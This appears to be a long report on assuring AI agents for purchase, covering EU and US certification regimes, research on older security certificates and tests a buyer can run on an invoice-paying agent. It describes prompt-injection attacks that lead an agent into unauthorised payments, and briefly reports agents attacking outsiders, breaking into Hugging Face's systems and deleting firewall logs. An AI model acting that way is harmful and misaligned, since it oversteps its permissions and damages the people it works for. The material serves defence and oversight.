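A lack of harmonised standards matters most for biometrics. A biometric supplier may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. If neither exists, it must use a notified body.

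Certifiers are preparing for this work. On 14 October 2026 BSI, the British standards body, announced three assessments, which Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes:

- The biometric assessment follows Annex VII, but BSI is not yet a notified body under the Act. For now, the assessment only helps a supplier prepare. The German certifier DEKRA has Dutch accreditation for similar work and had not announced a designation either.
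- The test for LLM applications measures qualities such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity in the finished product. It could show how often the invoice agent misreads an amount, but resistance to attack is not among the measures that Biometric Update lists.
- The risk management assessment examines how a supplier controls the risks of one product, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. It leads to a certificate and a technical report.

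The third comes closest to what the invoice agent's buyer needs, because it covers a product and produces a report. The buyer should check whether that report deals with unauthorised payments. None of the three replaces a legally required assessment.

### Product classes under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to connected hardware and software, with or without AI. It mostly leaves out services that run entirely in a supplier's cloud, but it covers a gateway that a customer installs on its own servers.

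Since 11 September 2026, the CRA has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Malicious code in a released product, as in October's attack on LiteLLM, is the kind of incident they would have to report, but a flaw like EchoLeak, which nobody is known to have exploited, would not trigger this duty. The CRA's other main duties, including conformity assessment, apply from 11 December 2027.

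The assessment depends on the product's class. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that "default" is an informal label, which the Commission used in draft guidance in March 2026.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, identity management systems | The manufacturer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or an accepted substitute; otherwise a notified body |
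| Important, class II | Firewalls, software for running virtual machines | A notified body, or a certifier under a European scheme such as EUCC |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A certifier under a European scheme if the Commission has made this compulsory; otherwise as for class II |

### Whether an agent gateway is an important product

FIOR's gateway gives each agent a certificate, checks what the agent may do and blocks everything else. The gateway's class depends on its core functionality, meaning what it mainly does, so including a small password store, for example, would not make it a password manager.

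Springlex's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), a copy of the Commission's technical descriptions, defines identity management systems as products that provide authentication or authorisation. They include software that controls the access of people, "devices or systems" to digital resources. An AI agent very likely counts as a system. The same category covers privileged access management, the control and monitoring of access rights inside an organisation. A rule that the invoice agent may start payments only during office hours seems to fit this description. Both kinds of product are in class I.

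A vendor that wanted the default class could argue that its gateway controls actions, not access. For example, the invoice agent already has access to the bank when the gateway decides whether to allow a €4,900 payment. The argument is weak for FIOR, because identity and permissions are central to its product. It would be stronger for a gateway that only scans an agent's messages for hidden instructions. But a product that filters traffic might count as a firewall, which would put it in class II.

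FIOR's gateway is therefore probably an important product of class I. From December 2027, FIOR could assess a new version itself only if harmonised standards or an accepted substitute covered the requirements and FIOR had applied them in full. Otherwise a notified body would have to examine the product's design or FIOR's quality system. NCC Group's report would not replace that assessment, though FIOR could presumably reuse much of the evidence. The rule is more lenient for open-source software, where a vendor can assess an important product itself if it publishes the technical documentation.

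The vendor classifies its product first, and a regulator may later disagree, so a buyer should ask for the vendor's classification and the reasons for it in writing. One case involving agents is already settled, because the Commission lists browsers with AI agent integration as class I products in its descriptions.

The CRA's requirements mainly concern a product's own security. Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) mentions protection against unauthorised access and the ability to fix flaws through updates. As with NCC Group's assessment, meeting these requirements would not show that a gateway stops bad payments. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the CRA's conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so the supplier doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. A buyer should still ask whether anyone tested the product for prompt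 injection.

### How FedRAMP's 20x reform changed the evidence

FedRAMP lets US agencies reuse one security review of a cloud service, but each agency still decides whether to authorise the service for its own use. FedRAMP also called its own approval an "authorization" until 2026, when it switched to "certification" to avoid confusion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

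Under the older process, Rev5, a provider had to find an agency willing to sponsor it, hire an outside assessor and compile hundreds or thousands of pages of paperwork (FedTech, *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?*, 2026). The new process, 20x, needs no sponsor. It replaces much of this paperwork with Key Security Indicators, short statements of security outcomes that the provider supports with measurements and automated checks. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was open to all providers and that new Rev5 applications would end on 11 June 2027.

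FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists automated protection and regular rotation of digital keys as one indicator. A provider might have described its rotation policy in a document under the old process, but under 20x it could run a daily check that lists every overdue key. If that check also compared revoked keys with working ones, it might have caught the master key that LiteLLM forgot.

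FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) no longer requires a separate report from the assessor. The assessor's results go into the provider's own record, so the provider controls much of how they are presented, but it must include the assessor's summary of any failures and disputes. Elevate's *FedRAMP 20X Assessment* says that assessors now verify the evidence without giving a pass or fail, and agencies judge the risk. The depth of the assessor's tests therefore matters, and FedRAMP (2026) found in its second pilot that assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be.

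FedRAMP certifications come in four classes. Classes B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and Class A is a new entry level. A provider can qualify for Class A with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months, its own account of seven indicators and some other material. An independent check of this package before submission is optional under the certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026). A false SOC 2 report, like those deepdelver alleges, could therefore help a provider get a Class A certification. However, FedRAMP asks for proof of the audit engagement, which should make outright forgery harder.

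### AI services in FedRAMP

In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritise conversational AI for federal workers, which let some services get through its process faster. To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on and separation of customers' data, as well as either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The criteria didn't cover how the AI behaves or how well it resists attack.

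FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* reports that by early November 2026, Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, had the first full Class C certification under 20x. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B certification from the pilot. Products from Anthropic were among nearly 100 in the certification process.

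Buyers should distinguish full certifications from pilot ones because, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, the final rules for Classes B and C require more assurance. FedRAMP's public marketplace has labelled the pilot certifications since 21 October. Its product pages now also list the outside services a product relies on, according to FedRAMP's change log (2026). Private companies can use these pages too, for example to look for the model provider behind an agent.

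The Key Security Indicators mostly concern ordinary cloud security, such as accounts, logs, backups and suppliers. One is directly useful for agents. Under it, providers should give "non-user accounts", which would include an agent's, only the access they need and only when they need it. The invoice agent's access to the bank, for example, could expire after each batch of payments. But a FedRAMP certificate, like a SOC 2 report, cannot replace an attack success rate.

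### NIST's work on agents

NIST may eventually fill part of this gap. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity (Collins, 2026, *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems*).

Its early publications were mostly requests for advice. One was a request for information on threats to agents, safeguards and ways to assess them. Pillsbury reported that another, a concept paper on how to identify agents and limit their permissions, could lead to a demonstration using existing identity standards. NIST also planned April sessions with the finance, health and education sectors, and promised research and guidance later.

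None of these early publications offered a certificate or set requirements that an auditor could check an agent against. If the invoice agent's supplier advertises that it is "aligned with" the initiative, the buyer should ask which document it means and who verified the claim. Taking part in a consultation does not show that an agent is secure.

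## Whether older security certificates predicted fewer breaches

Certificates for AI agents are too new to have a track record, since AIUC-1 dates from 2025. Older certificates for websites, online shops, chips and whole companies have a mixed one. One privacy seal was more common on bad websites than on good ones, while companies with a UK government certificate make far fewer insurance claims. Neither certificate was assigned at random, so it is hard to tell how much difference certification itself made.

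### Why bad websites sought the TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold the best-known privacy seal for websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites with and without such seals. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and checked the site's downloads for spyware.

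| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe-certified sites still did worse than uncertified sites on SiteAdvisor's tests after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. They also did worse when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways than simpler sites can.

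Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones and an offer attracts the bad ones most. A site that sends spam has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and if the certifier barely checks, the seal costs it only the fee, which at TRUSTe was at most $7,999 a year. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require a member to change anything in response to any of them.

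A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less, although about 95% of sites with the seal were trustworthy.

Adverse selection should get worse over time, as bad sites take advantage of a reputation that good ones built. The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But Edelman applied recent ratings to old membership lists, so a site that went bad after joining would appear to have been bad all along.

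TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. The objection has some merit, because SiteAdvisor marked sites down for heavy emailing and bundled adware, which TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His study is good evidence that an easily obtained certificate can attract untrustworthy sites, but it did not measure breaches.

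BBBOnLine, the US Better Business Bureau's scheme, evaluated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its better result rests on only three bad sites, and if its members had been no better than other websites, three or fewer would still have appeared about 7% of the time. The scheme was also slow, and it closed to new applicants after issuing a few hundred certificates.

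### Payment-card scanners that passed a faulty shop

Online shops that take card payments have to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. To show that they meet it, most smaller shops fill in a questionnaire and have an outside company scan their site every quarter. Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these scans in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) by building a fake shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could find from outside. They used six scanning services, four of which the industry's PCI Council had approved. After each scan they fixed only what the service told them to fix, and once the shop had passed they counted the remaining flaws.

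The best service passed the shop with 7 of the 29 flaws unfixed, and the others passed it with 15 to 25 unfixed. The rules required the shop to fix 26 of the 29. No service noticed that the shop sent login details unencrypted, and none found either of two SQL injection flaws. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required a fix.

This is the most convincing of the negative studies because the researchers knew which flaws were there, and the result doesn't depend on which shops seek certificates or what they admit. But it covers only six services and one shop, and it dates from 2019.

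Rahaman and colleagues also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail. This figure is weaker evidence because the researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, and they had no uncertified shops for comparison. The most common of these flaws, found in 63% of shops, was a failure to check that scripts from other websites were unaltered, which is less serious than an open database.

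Scanning services have a reason to be lenient, since a shop that keeps failing may switch to another service. The PCI Council can remove a service from its approved list, and it told the researchers that it keeps changing its test sites so that services can't learn in advance what to find. The questionnaire does little to make up for a weak scan, because a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version.

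### The ROCA flaw in certified chips

Infineon's security chips had passed demanding evaluations but still contained a flaw called ROCA, so a weak check can't explain it. The chips generated pairs of RSA keys, a public one to share and a private one to keep secret. Because of a mistake in Infineon's software, the secret numbers behind each pair followed a pattern that let anyone with the public key calculate the private one. CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, from the Czech research centre that helped find the flaw, puts the cost at no more than $76 of rented computing for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by October 2017 and thought there might be many more.

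Certified devices with the flaw had been on the market since at least 2012. Their certificates included Common Criteria at EAL5+, a high level, and FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products. The researchers found the flaw by looking for statistical patterns in a large number of keys, without taking a chip apart. An evaluation laboratory could have run the same analysis.

One flawed part can also undermine many certificates. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) linked the ROCA vulnerability directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates and found another 119 that referred to those. Estonia's identity cards contained an affected chip. An Austrian notice about the flaw went to EU members in June 2017, but it named other products. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election with online voting. AI agents have a similar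 weakness because many suppliers build on the same few models.

A single flaw can't show whether certified chips are more or less secure than uncertified ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of failures in Common Criteria evaluations, names two other serious flaws in products certified at high levels, TPM-Fail and Minerva. Researchers may also examine such products more closely because so much depends on them.

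### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The best-known positive figures come from Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. For the higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held the basic certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Plus.

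*Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which Pye Tait Consulting wrote for the UK government, cites 2022 insurance data showing that organisations with the Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In October 2024, the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* gave the figure as 92% and presented it as proof that the scheme works. A government campaign in February 2026 also used 92%, this time for "last year". Either the figure was the same in both periods or the campaign reused an old one.

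Insurance claims are better evidence than a survey, because a company that has lost money has a reason to report it to its insurer. Comparing holders of the same policy also helps. But a buyer would also want to know how many claims the percentages are based on, and whether the comparison adjusted for company size and industry. Size matters because about 31% of large UK businesses had the certificate in 2023, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff.

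The headline figures also combine the two levels, so they don't show whether hands-on testing leads to fewer claims than self-assessment. The insurer could presumably find out by separating its data by level.

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. It asked about confidence rather than try to count successful attacks, explaining that attacks may be rare and victims may not want to disclose them. Of the holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. Organisations without the certificate were about as confident in their security, which Pye Tait Consulting said was probably due to overconfidence.

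The minister also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation, published the same day, only 8% of holders had noticed a fall in such incidents, while 57% found it too difficult to judge. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had the certificate, so the record numbers of attacks in the UK are poor evidence against the scheme, although The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted them with the government's enthusiasm.

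The evidence for the controls themselves is better. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested, compared with none when the controls were absent. Certification could therefore plausibly reduce claims if it leads a company to adopt controls it would otherwise have left out, but many certificate holders said they would probably have adopted them anyway.

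### HITRUST's breach rates

HITRUST is a US company that began by certifying the security of healthcare data and now certifies other industries too. HITRUST (2026) reports that 0.38% of the systems it certifies, which it calls environments, had a reported breach in 2025, down from 0.59% in 2024 and 0.64% in both 2022 and 2023.

HITRUST contrasts these rates with surveys in which 40% or more of companies reported a breach. The comparison is misleading because HITRUST counts certified systems, while the surveys count whole companies. If a company has 50 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one is breached is 39% (1 − 0.99^50). A survey could therefore show a rate of about 40% even if each company's systems were nearly as safe as HITRUST-certified ones. One of the surveys counted attacks as well as breaches.

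HITRUST also checked the 50 largest healthcare breaches reported to the US government in 2025 and found that none had happened in a certified system. This is a better test because it doesn't rely on certified companies to report their own breaches to HITRUST. The strength of the evidence depends on how common certification is. If 2% of healthcare systems were certified and certification made no difference, there would still be a 36% chance that all 50 breaches happened in uncertified systems (0.98^50).

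Contracts require certified companies to tell HITRUST about breaches, and HITRUST monitors public reports. For its most demanding certificate, an outside assessor also asks about breaches after a year. These checks should catch large incidents, but a company could miss a small one or choose not to report it. HITRUST sells the certificates, so it has an interest in a low breach figure.

### Three explanations for a lower breach rate

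Certified companies could have fewer breaches because certification made them more secure, because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates, or because certified companies report breaches differently.

If careful companies are more likely to get certified, that alone can produce a large difference in insurance claims. Suppose that 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that certification changes nothing. If 95% of certified companies are careful and only 30% of the others are, 1.45% of certified companies and 7.3% of the others would make a claim each year. Certified companies would then make 80% fewer claims, the same difference as in the 2022 data.

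The 92% figure is harder to explain by selection alone, because the riskiest companies would have to make claims at least 12.5 times as often as the safest (1 / 0.08). That is possible, since some businesses barely use the internet and others depend on it. But such a large gap makes it more likely that certification, or a difference in reporting, accounts for some of it.

Differences in reporting could bias the figures in either direction. A certified company may hide a breach to protect its certificate. It may also notice more breaches than other companies do, and 64% of Cyber Essentials holders said the scheme made it easier to identify a common attack.

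A buyer who only wants to pick a safe supplier may not care which explanation is right, because a certificate that merely identifies careful companies is still useful. But if that is all certificates do, requiring a careless supplier to get certified won't make it safer. As more buyers require the certificate, more careless companies will get it, and it will become a worse guide to which companies are careful.

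### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could recruit companies that want a certificate, choose half at random to get it now, and have the rest wait a year. Both groups would contain a similar mix of careful and careless companies. To avoid differences in reporting, all the companies would have the same insurance policy, and an outsider would test their systems at the start and end of the year without knowing which were certified.

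The experiment would be a manageable size. If 2% of uncertified companies make a claim each year and certification halves this, it would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of the companies offered certification completed it, each group would need nearly 11,000. By early 2024, Cyber Essentials was issuing more than 3,500 certificates a month, though many were renewals.

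A cheaper study could use the UK government's rule that suppliers need Cyber Essentials for certain contracts. Researchers could measure how claims changed after certification at companies that the rule forced to certify, and compare that with the change over the same period at similar contractors that the rule didn't affect. There should be plenty of companies in the first group, since 35% of certificate holders gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified.

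None of the studies described here used either design. Pye Tait Consulting considered following organisations from before certification to afterwards, but chose a comparison survey because it was quicker. Public breach data may not help much either. ITRC's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) found that only 24% of US breach notices in the first half of the year described how the attackers got in, the lowest share ITRC had recorded. Without that detail, a researcher can't tell whether a breach involved anything the certificate covered.

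### Features that go with better results

Janovsky and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on which parts of an evaluation matter. They matched about 5,400 Common Criteria certificates with a public vulnerability database. They left smartcards out of the main analysis because smartcard flaws rarely appear in that database. They checked whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. In the table, 0 means no relationship and −1 means that stricter evaluation always went with fewer or less severe flaws.

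| Part of the evaluation | Number of flaws | Severity of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control over versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products that were evaluated more strictly had about the same number of flaws, but the flaws were somewhat less severe. This modestly supports hands-on testing, but no more than it supports tracking versions and changes, which is mostly paperwork. The study can't separate the effects of the two because products at higher levels usually get stricter treatment on everything. Careful vendors may also choose higher levels, and the study had no uncertified products for comparison.

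The argument for penalizing lax certifiers rests mainly on cases where certifiers faced no penalties. TRUSTe charged a fee for each seal and told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. Edelman suggests making negligent certifiers liable and publishing the complaints that certifiers receive. HITRUST reviews every assessment itself before issuing a certificate, which should make it harder for assessors to be lenient. But the payment-card scanners did badly even though the PCI Council could remove them, so the threat of a penalty may achieve little unless someone regularly checks the certifier's work. None of these studies compares certifiers that face penalties with similar ones that don't.

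Narrow technical requirements look promising because of Cyber Essentials, which has five controls specific enough for an assessor to test. The payment-card rules were also specific, but the scanners still missed most of the web application flaws. Specific rules therefore seem to help only when the checker can detect violations, and they can still leave out the real danger. For example, Janovsky and colleagues mention a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect to its local network.

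The invoice agent's buyer can reasonably look for all three features, but the evidence for each comes from one or two studies, none of them about AI. Better evidence would be easier to get for agents than for companies, because researchers can attack a copy of an agent instead of waiting for a breach. To find out whether certification itself makes agents safer, a laboratory would have to attack them before and after certification, and attack uncertified agents on the same dates, because models also improve without certification. AIUC could start by publishing how each agent did on its first attempt.

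## A worked purchase of one agent

Before researchers settle whether certificates work, the company that wants the invoice agent has to decide which claims about the agent matter, what evidence would support each one, and how much the agent may do given that evidence. It can take most of these claims from the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies published in May 2026, and from the interim advice that the UK's NCSC published in August, which Turner describes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

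### Six claims to prove

The joint guidance contains dozens of recommendations, many of them for developers. Six directly concern whether the invoice agent could lose the company's money, and both documents support these six.

The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. If the invoice agent uses the finance manager's login, nobody can tell from the records which of them made a payment, and the company can't lock out one without the other. The agent should also have only the permissions it needs for its task (least privilege). The NCSC advises running agents in a sandbox that blocks all network connections except those on an approved list. The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction allows no outside connections, so it wouldn't work for an agent that has to reach a bank.

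The agencies want agents to have no write access to the logs, and the NCSC advises making logs unalterable where possible. The NCSC also says a company should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. People should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the agencies specify that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions count as high-impact.

These six claims don't include resistance to prompt injection because the NCSC warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model. The buyer should instead run its tests as if an attacker already controlled the agent. This makes the tests much easier, because an employee can log in with the agent's credentials and try a forbidden action directly, without first writing an email that fools the model.

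| Claim | Weakest evidence that would do | Evidence that would not | Test the buyer can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity, which no person or other program uses | A list of accounts from the buyer's systems, and a day of activity under the agent's account | A SOC 2 finding that every employee has a personal login | Disable the agent's account. The agent should stop working and nobody else should lose access |
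| The agent has only the permissions it needs | A list of the permissions it actually holds, exported after installation | A policy promising "least privilege" | Log in as the agent and try ten forbidden actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details |
| The agent can connect only to agreed services | The network rules in force, and a record of refused connections | A diagram of the system | From the agent's sandbox, try to open an outside website and to contact the bank directly |
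| Nobody can change the agent's records without leaving a trace | Copies that go immediately to storage that neither the agent nor the supplier can alter | A promise to keep logs for a year | Alter an entry with the agent's login, then with an administrator's, and compare it with the copy |
| An employee can stop the agent at any hour it runs | A timed drill on the buyer's own installation | A screenshot of the "off" switch | Start 20 test payments, press stop halfway and count how many still go out |
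| No payment goes out unless an employee has approved its amount and destination | A code review of the route to the bank, and a few hundred refused test payments | A sample of past payments, all with approvals | Send payments with no approval, with an approval for another account, and with the approval service down |

If the supplier hosts the agent on its own servers, the buyer can't run all of these tests alone. It can ask the supplier's engineers to run them on a video call, as long as the buyer picks the forbidden actions and the supplier doesn't know them beforehand.

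### Testing what the agent's login can do

To check the least-privilege claim, the buyer first lists what the invoice agent needs to do: read one mailbox, read the order database and create payments for approval. It doesn't need to send or delete email, edit suppliers' records or approve anything. The buyer then exports the permissions the agent's account has in each system and compares them with the list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations often grant too much access, and give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox when it needs only one.

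The exported list can be incomplete because an account may also inherit permissions from a group. So an employee logs in with the agent's credentials and tries the forbidden actions.

Asking the agent to do these things would be a much weaker test. A model that answers "I'm not allowed to change bank details" may have the permission anyway, and different wording may get a different answer. An "access denied" message from the supplier database doesn't depend on the wording. In one of the agencies' invented cases, somebody outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

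The buyer should also remove a permission while the agent is running. Some systems check permissions only when the agent starts, and the agencies warn that an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. If the agent can still read the order database ten minutes after the buyer revokes its access, the supplier needs to fix the problem before the buyer signs the contract.

The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, and suggests using a proxy that adds them to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. A hijacked agent then can't leak the credentials, although it can still misuse the connection.

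A SOC 2 report does not replace any of this. About a month after LiteLLM announced its new report, attackers found a login token that its agents had been using, which had far more permissions than the agents needed.

### Testing the stop button

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that strong AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. The invoice agent is more modest, but it still consists of a program on the supplier's servers, a model that another company runs, a gateway at the buyer and a queue of payments at the bank. Shutting down the program won't recall payments that are already in the queue. The NCSC notes that a company may also have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. The buyer's most reliable way to stop the agent is one it controls itself, such as disabling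 the agent's account at the gateway.

In the drill, whoever would be on duty should press stop, not the engineer who built the switch. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says someone has to be able to do it "without a meeting".

Suppose six of the 20 test payments still go out after the employee presses stop. A likely cause is that disabling the account doesn't cancel the agent's login token, which works until it expires. If tokens last an hour and the agent can make one payment a minute, it could make 60 more payments, or $3 million at $50,000 each. Five-minute tokens would reduce the total to $250,000. A daily limit of $100,000 at the bank would cap it at that amount, however long the tokens last.

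A stop button also does nothing until somebody notices a problem. The possible loss is roughly

(time to notice + time to stop) × payments per hour × amount per payment.

If the agent makes two $50,000 payments an hour, and the company takes four hours to notice and five minutes to stop it, the loss is about $400,000. Nearly all of that is lost before anyone tries to stop the agent. AISI watches its software more closely than most accounts departments do. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test in July, AISI's monitoring flagged the unusual traffic, and staff began reviewing it within minutes and stopped all related tests, but the agent had already submitted malicious code to a public project.

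An automatic stop can help, such as one that suspends the agent after three refused payments in an hour. Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Automatic stops will sometimes trigger unnecessarily, but for an invoice agent that usually just means some suppliers get paid a few hours late. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people can intervene.

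### Evidence for an agent that pays $50,000 unaided

These tests would be excessive for some agents. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* summarises a toolkit for supervisors from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. The toolkit's factors include how severe the harm from an incident could be and how much control a person has. The system may only make suggestions, act only if a person approves, act unless a person objects, or act with nobody involved.

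Compare an agent that searches a company's contracts and shows employees what it finds with an invoice agent that can pay $50,000 without approval.

| Claim | Search agent that only reads | Agent that pays $50,000 unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity | The supplier's declaration | Account list and test |
| Least privilege | A test that employees see only the files they may open | Exported permissions and forbidden actions, repeated after changes |
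| Isolation | A test, because an answer can carry data out | A test of every route to the bank as well |
| Tamper-evident logs | Ordinary logs | Copies that the supplier can't alter |
| Immediate stop | A way to disable the account | Timed drills, an automatic stop and a limit at the bank |
| Human approval | Not needed | Missing by design, so other evidence has to replace it |

A read-only agent can still leak data, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak case just by showing an answer. Isolation therefore matters for the search agent too if the contracts are confidential. If the agent searches only published product manuals, the supplier's own description may be enough evidence on every point.

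The most important difference is in the last row. Without an employee to approve payments, the buyer must rely far more on the agent's resistance to attack, which is the hardest thing to prove. Suppose 100 malicious invoices arrive in a year, and the agent has resisted all 500 attacks in a test. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.6% of such attacks might succeed, so the expected loss could be as high as $30,000 a year (100 × 0.006 × $50,000). After 3,000 tests without a successful attack, that upper limit falls to $5,000. The extra 2,500 tests would then be worth up to $25,000 a year to the buyer.

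The 3/n rule doesn't cover new kinds of attack, so the buyer also needs an independent red team that adapts its attacks to this agent and tests it with the payment tools connected. CREST, a non-profit body for security testing firms, has launched a standard and accreditation for firms that test systems built on language models, according to Professional Security. The accreditation helps the buyer choose a tester, but it covers the firm's methods and skills, so the buyer still has to check how the firm tested this agent.

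The account-number check would probably protect the company better than any number of tests, because a thief would first have to get their own account number onto the supplier's record. It would not stop the company from paying an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier that contains a hidden instruction to pay without looking at the order. To prevent that, ordinary code also has to compare the amount with the order.

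Even with all this evidence, letting the agent pay $50,000 without an employee's approval looks unwise. The agencies still advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and the benefit is small. If the company gets 2,000 invoices a month and an employee spends two minutes approving each, approval takes about 67 hours a month, less than half of one person's job. If only the 300 largest invoices need approval, it takes ten hours.

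### Changes that make old evidence useless

Suppose the invoice agent passes every check in November. In January the supplier replaces the agent's model, and in February the buyer's IT department connects the agent to a second bank. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports a warning from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, that a new tool or prompt can change what an agent does and what it can do.

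AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company behind AIUC-1 sent to the FSB in July 2026, has the longest list of changes that should lead to a new assessment. The list includes changes of model, prompts, filters, data sources, tools, permissions, approval thresholds and hosting, as well as new countries and customers, which are easy to overlook. For example, an invoice filter tested only in English may do badly once the company using it opens an office in Poland. AIUC sells repeated tests, so it benefits from a long list, and it discloses its commercial interest. But it also recommends retesting only what a change affects, provided someone can show that the rest is unaffected.

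| Event | Evidence that no longer applies | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Attack success rates and tests of how the agent behaves when it can't finish a task | Two weeks' notice, results of a retest, and the option to keep the old model until they arrive |
| The supplier changes prompts or filters | Attack success rates | Notice, and a rerun of the fixed set of attacks |
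| The supplier adds a tool | Isolation, permissions, the stop drill and attack success rates | The tool stays off until the buyer turns it on |
| The supplier asks for wider permissions | The permissions test and the estimate of possible losses | The buyer's written consent |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | Clean results from tests that didn't include it | A test within 30 days, with the result sent to customers |
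| An incident at the supplier or another customer | Possibly everything, until the cause is known | A report within 24 hours and a written explanation later |

The evidence for the account-number check, the network rules and the copies of the logs still applies when the model changes, so the buyer doesn't have to start again.

Notice periods need an exception for urgent security fixes, so that the supplier doesn't have to delay a repair for two weeks. The supplier can tell customers on the same day and retest afterwards. The contract should also require the supplier to pass on any notice from the company that provides its model, because the buyer has no contract with that company and might otherwise never learn of a change.

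None of these terms covers the second bank, which the buyer connected itself. The buyer needs its own rule that someone must rerun the relevant tests from the table of claims before the agent gets any new tool or permission. Most of these tests take less than a day.

### Reports, audits and liability

The contract should entitle the buyer to full audit and red-team reports, including their scope and any exceptions, not just a certificate or summary. It should name the reports and set a deadline for delivering each one after completion. If it promises only "reasonable information on request", the parties could end up arguing during an incident about what is reasonable.

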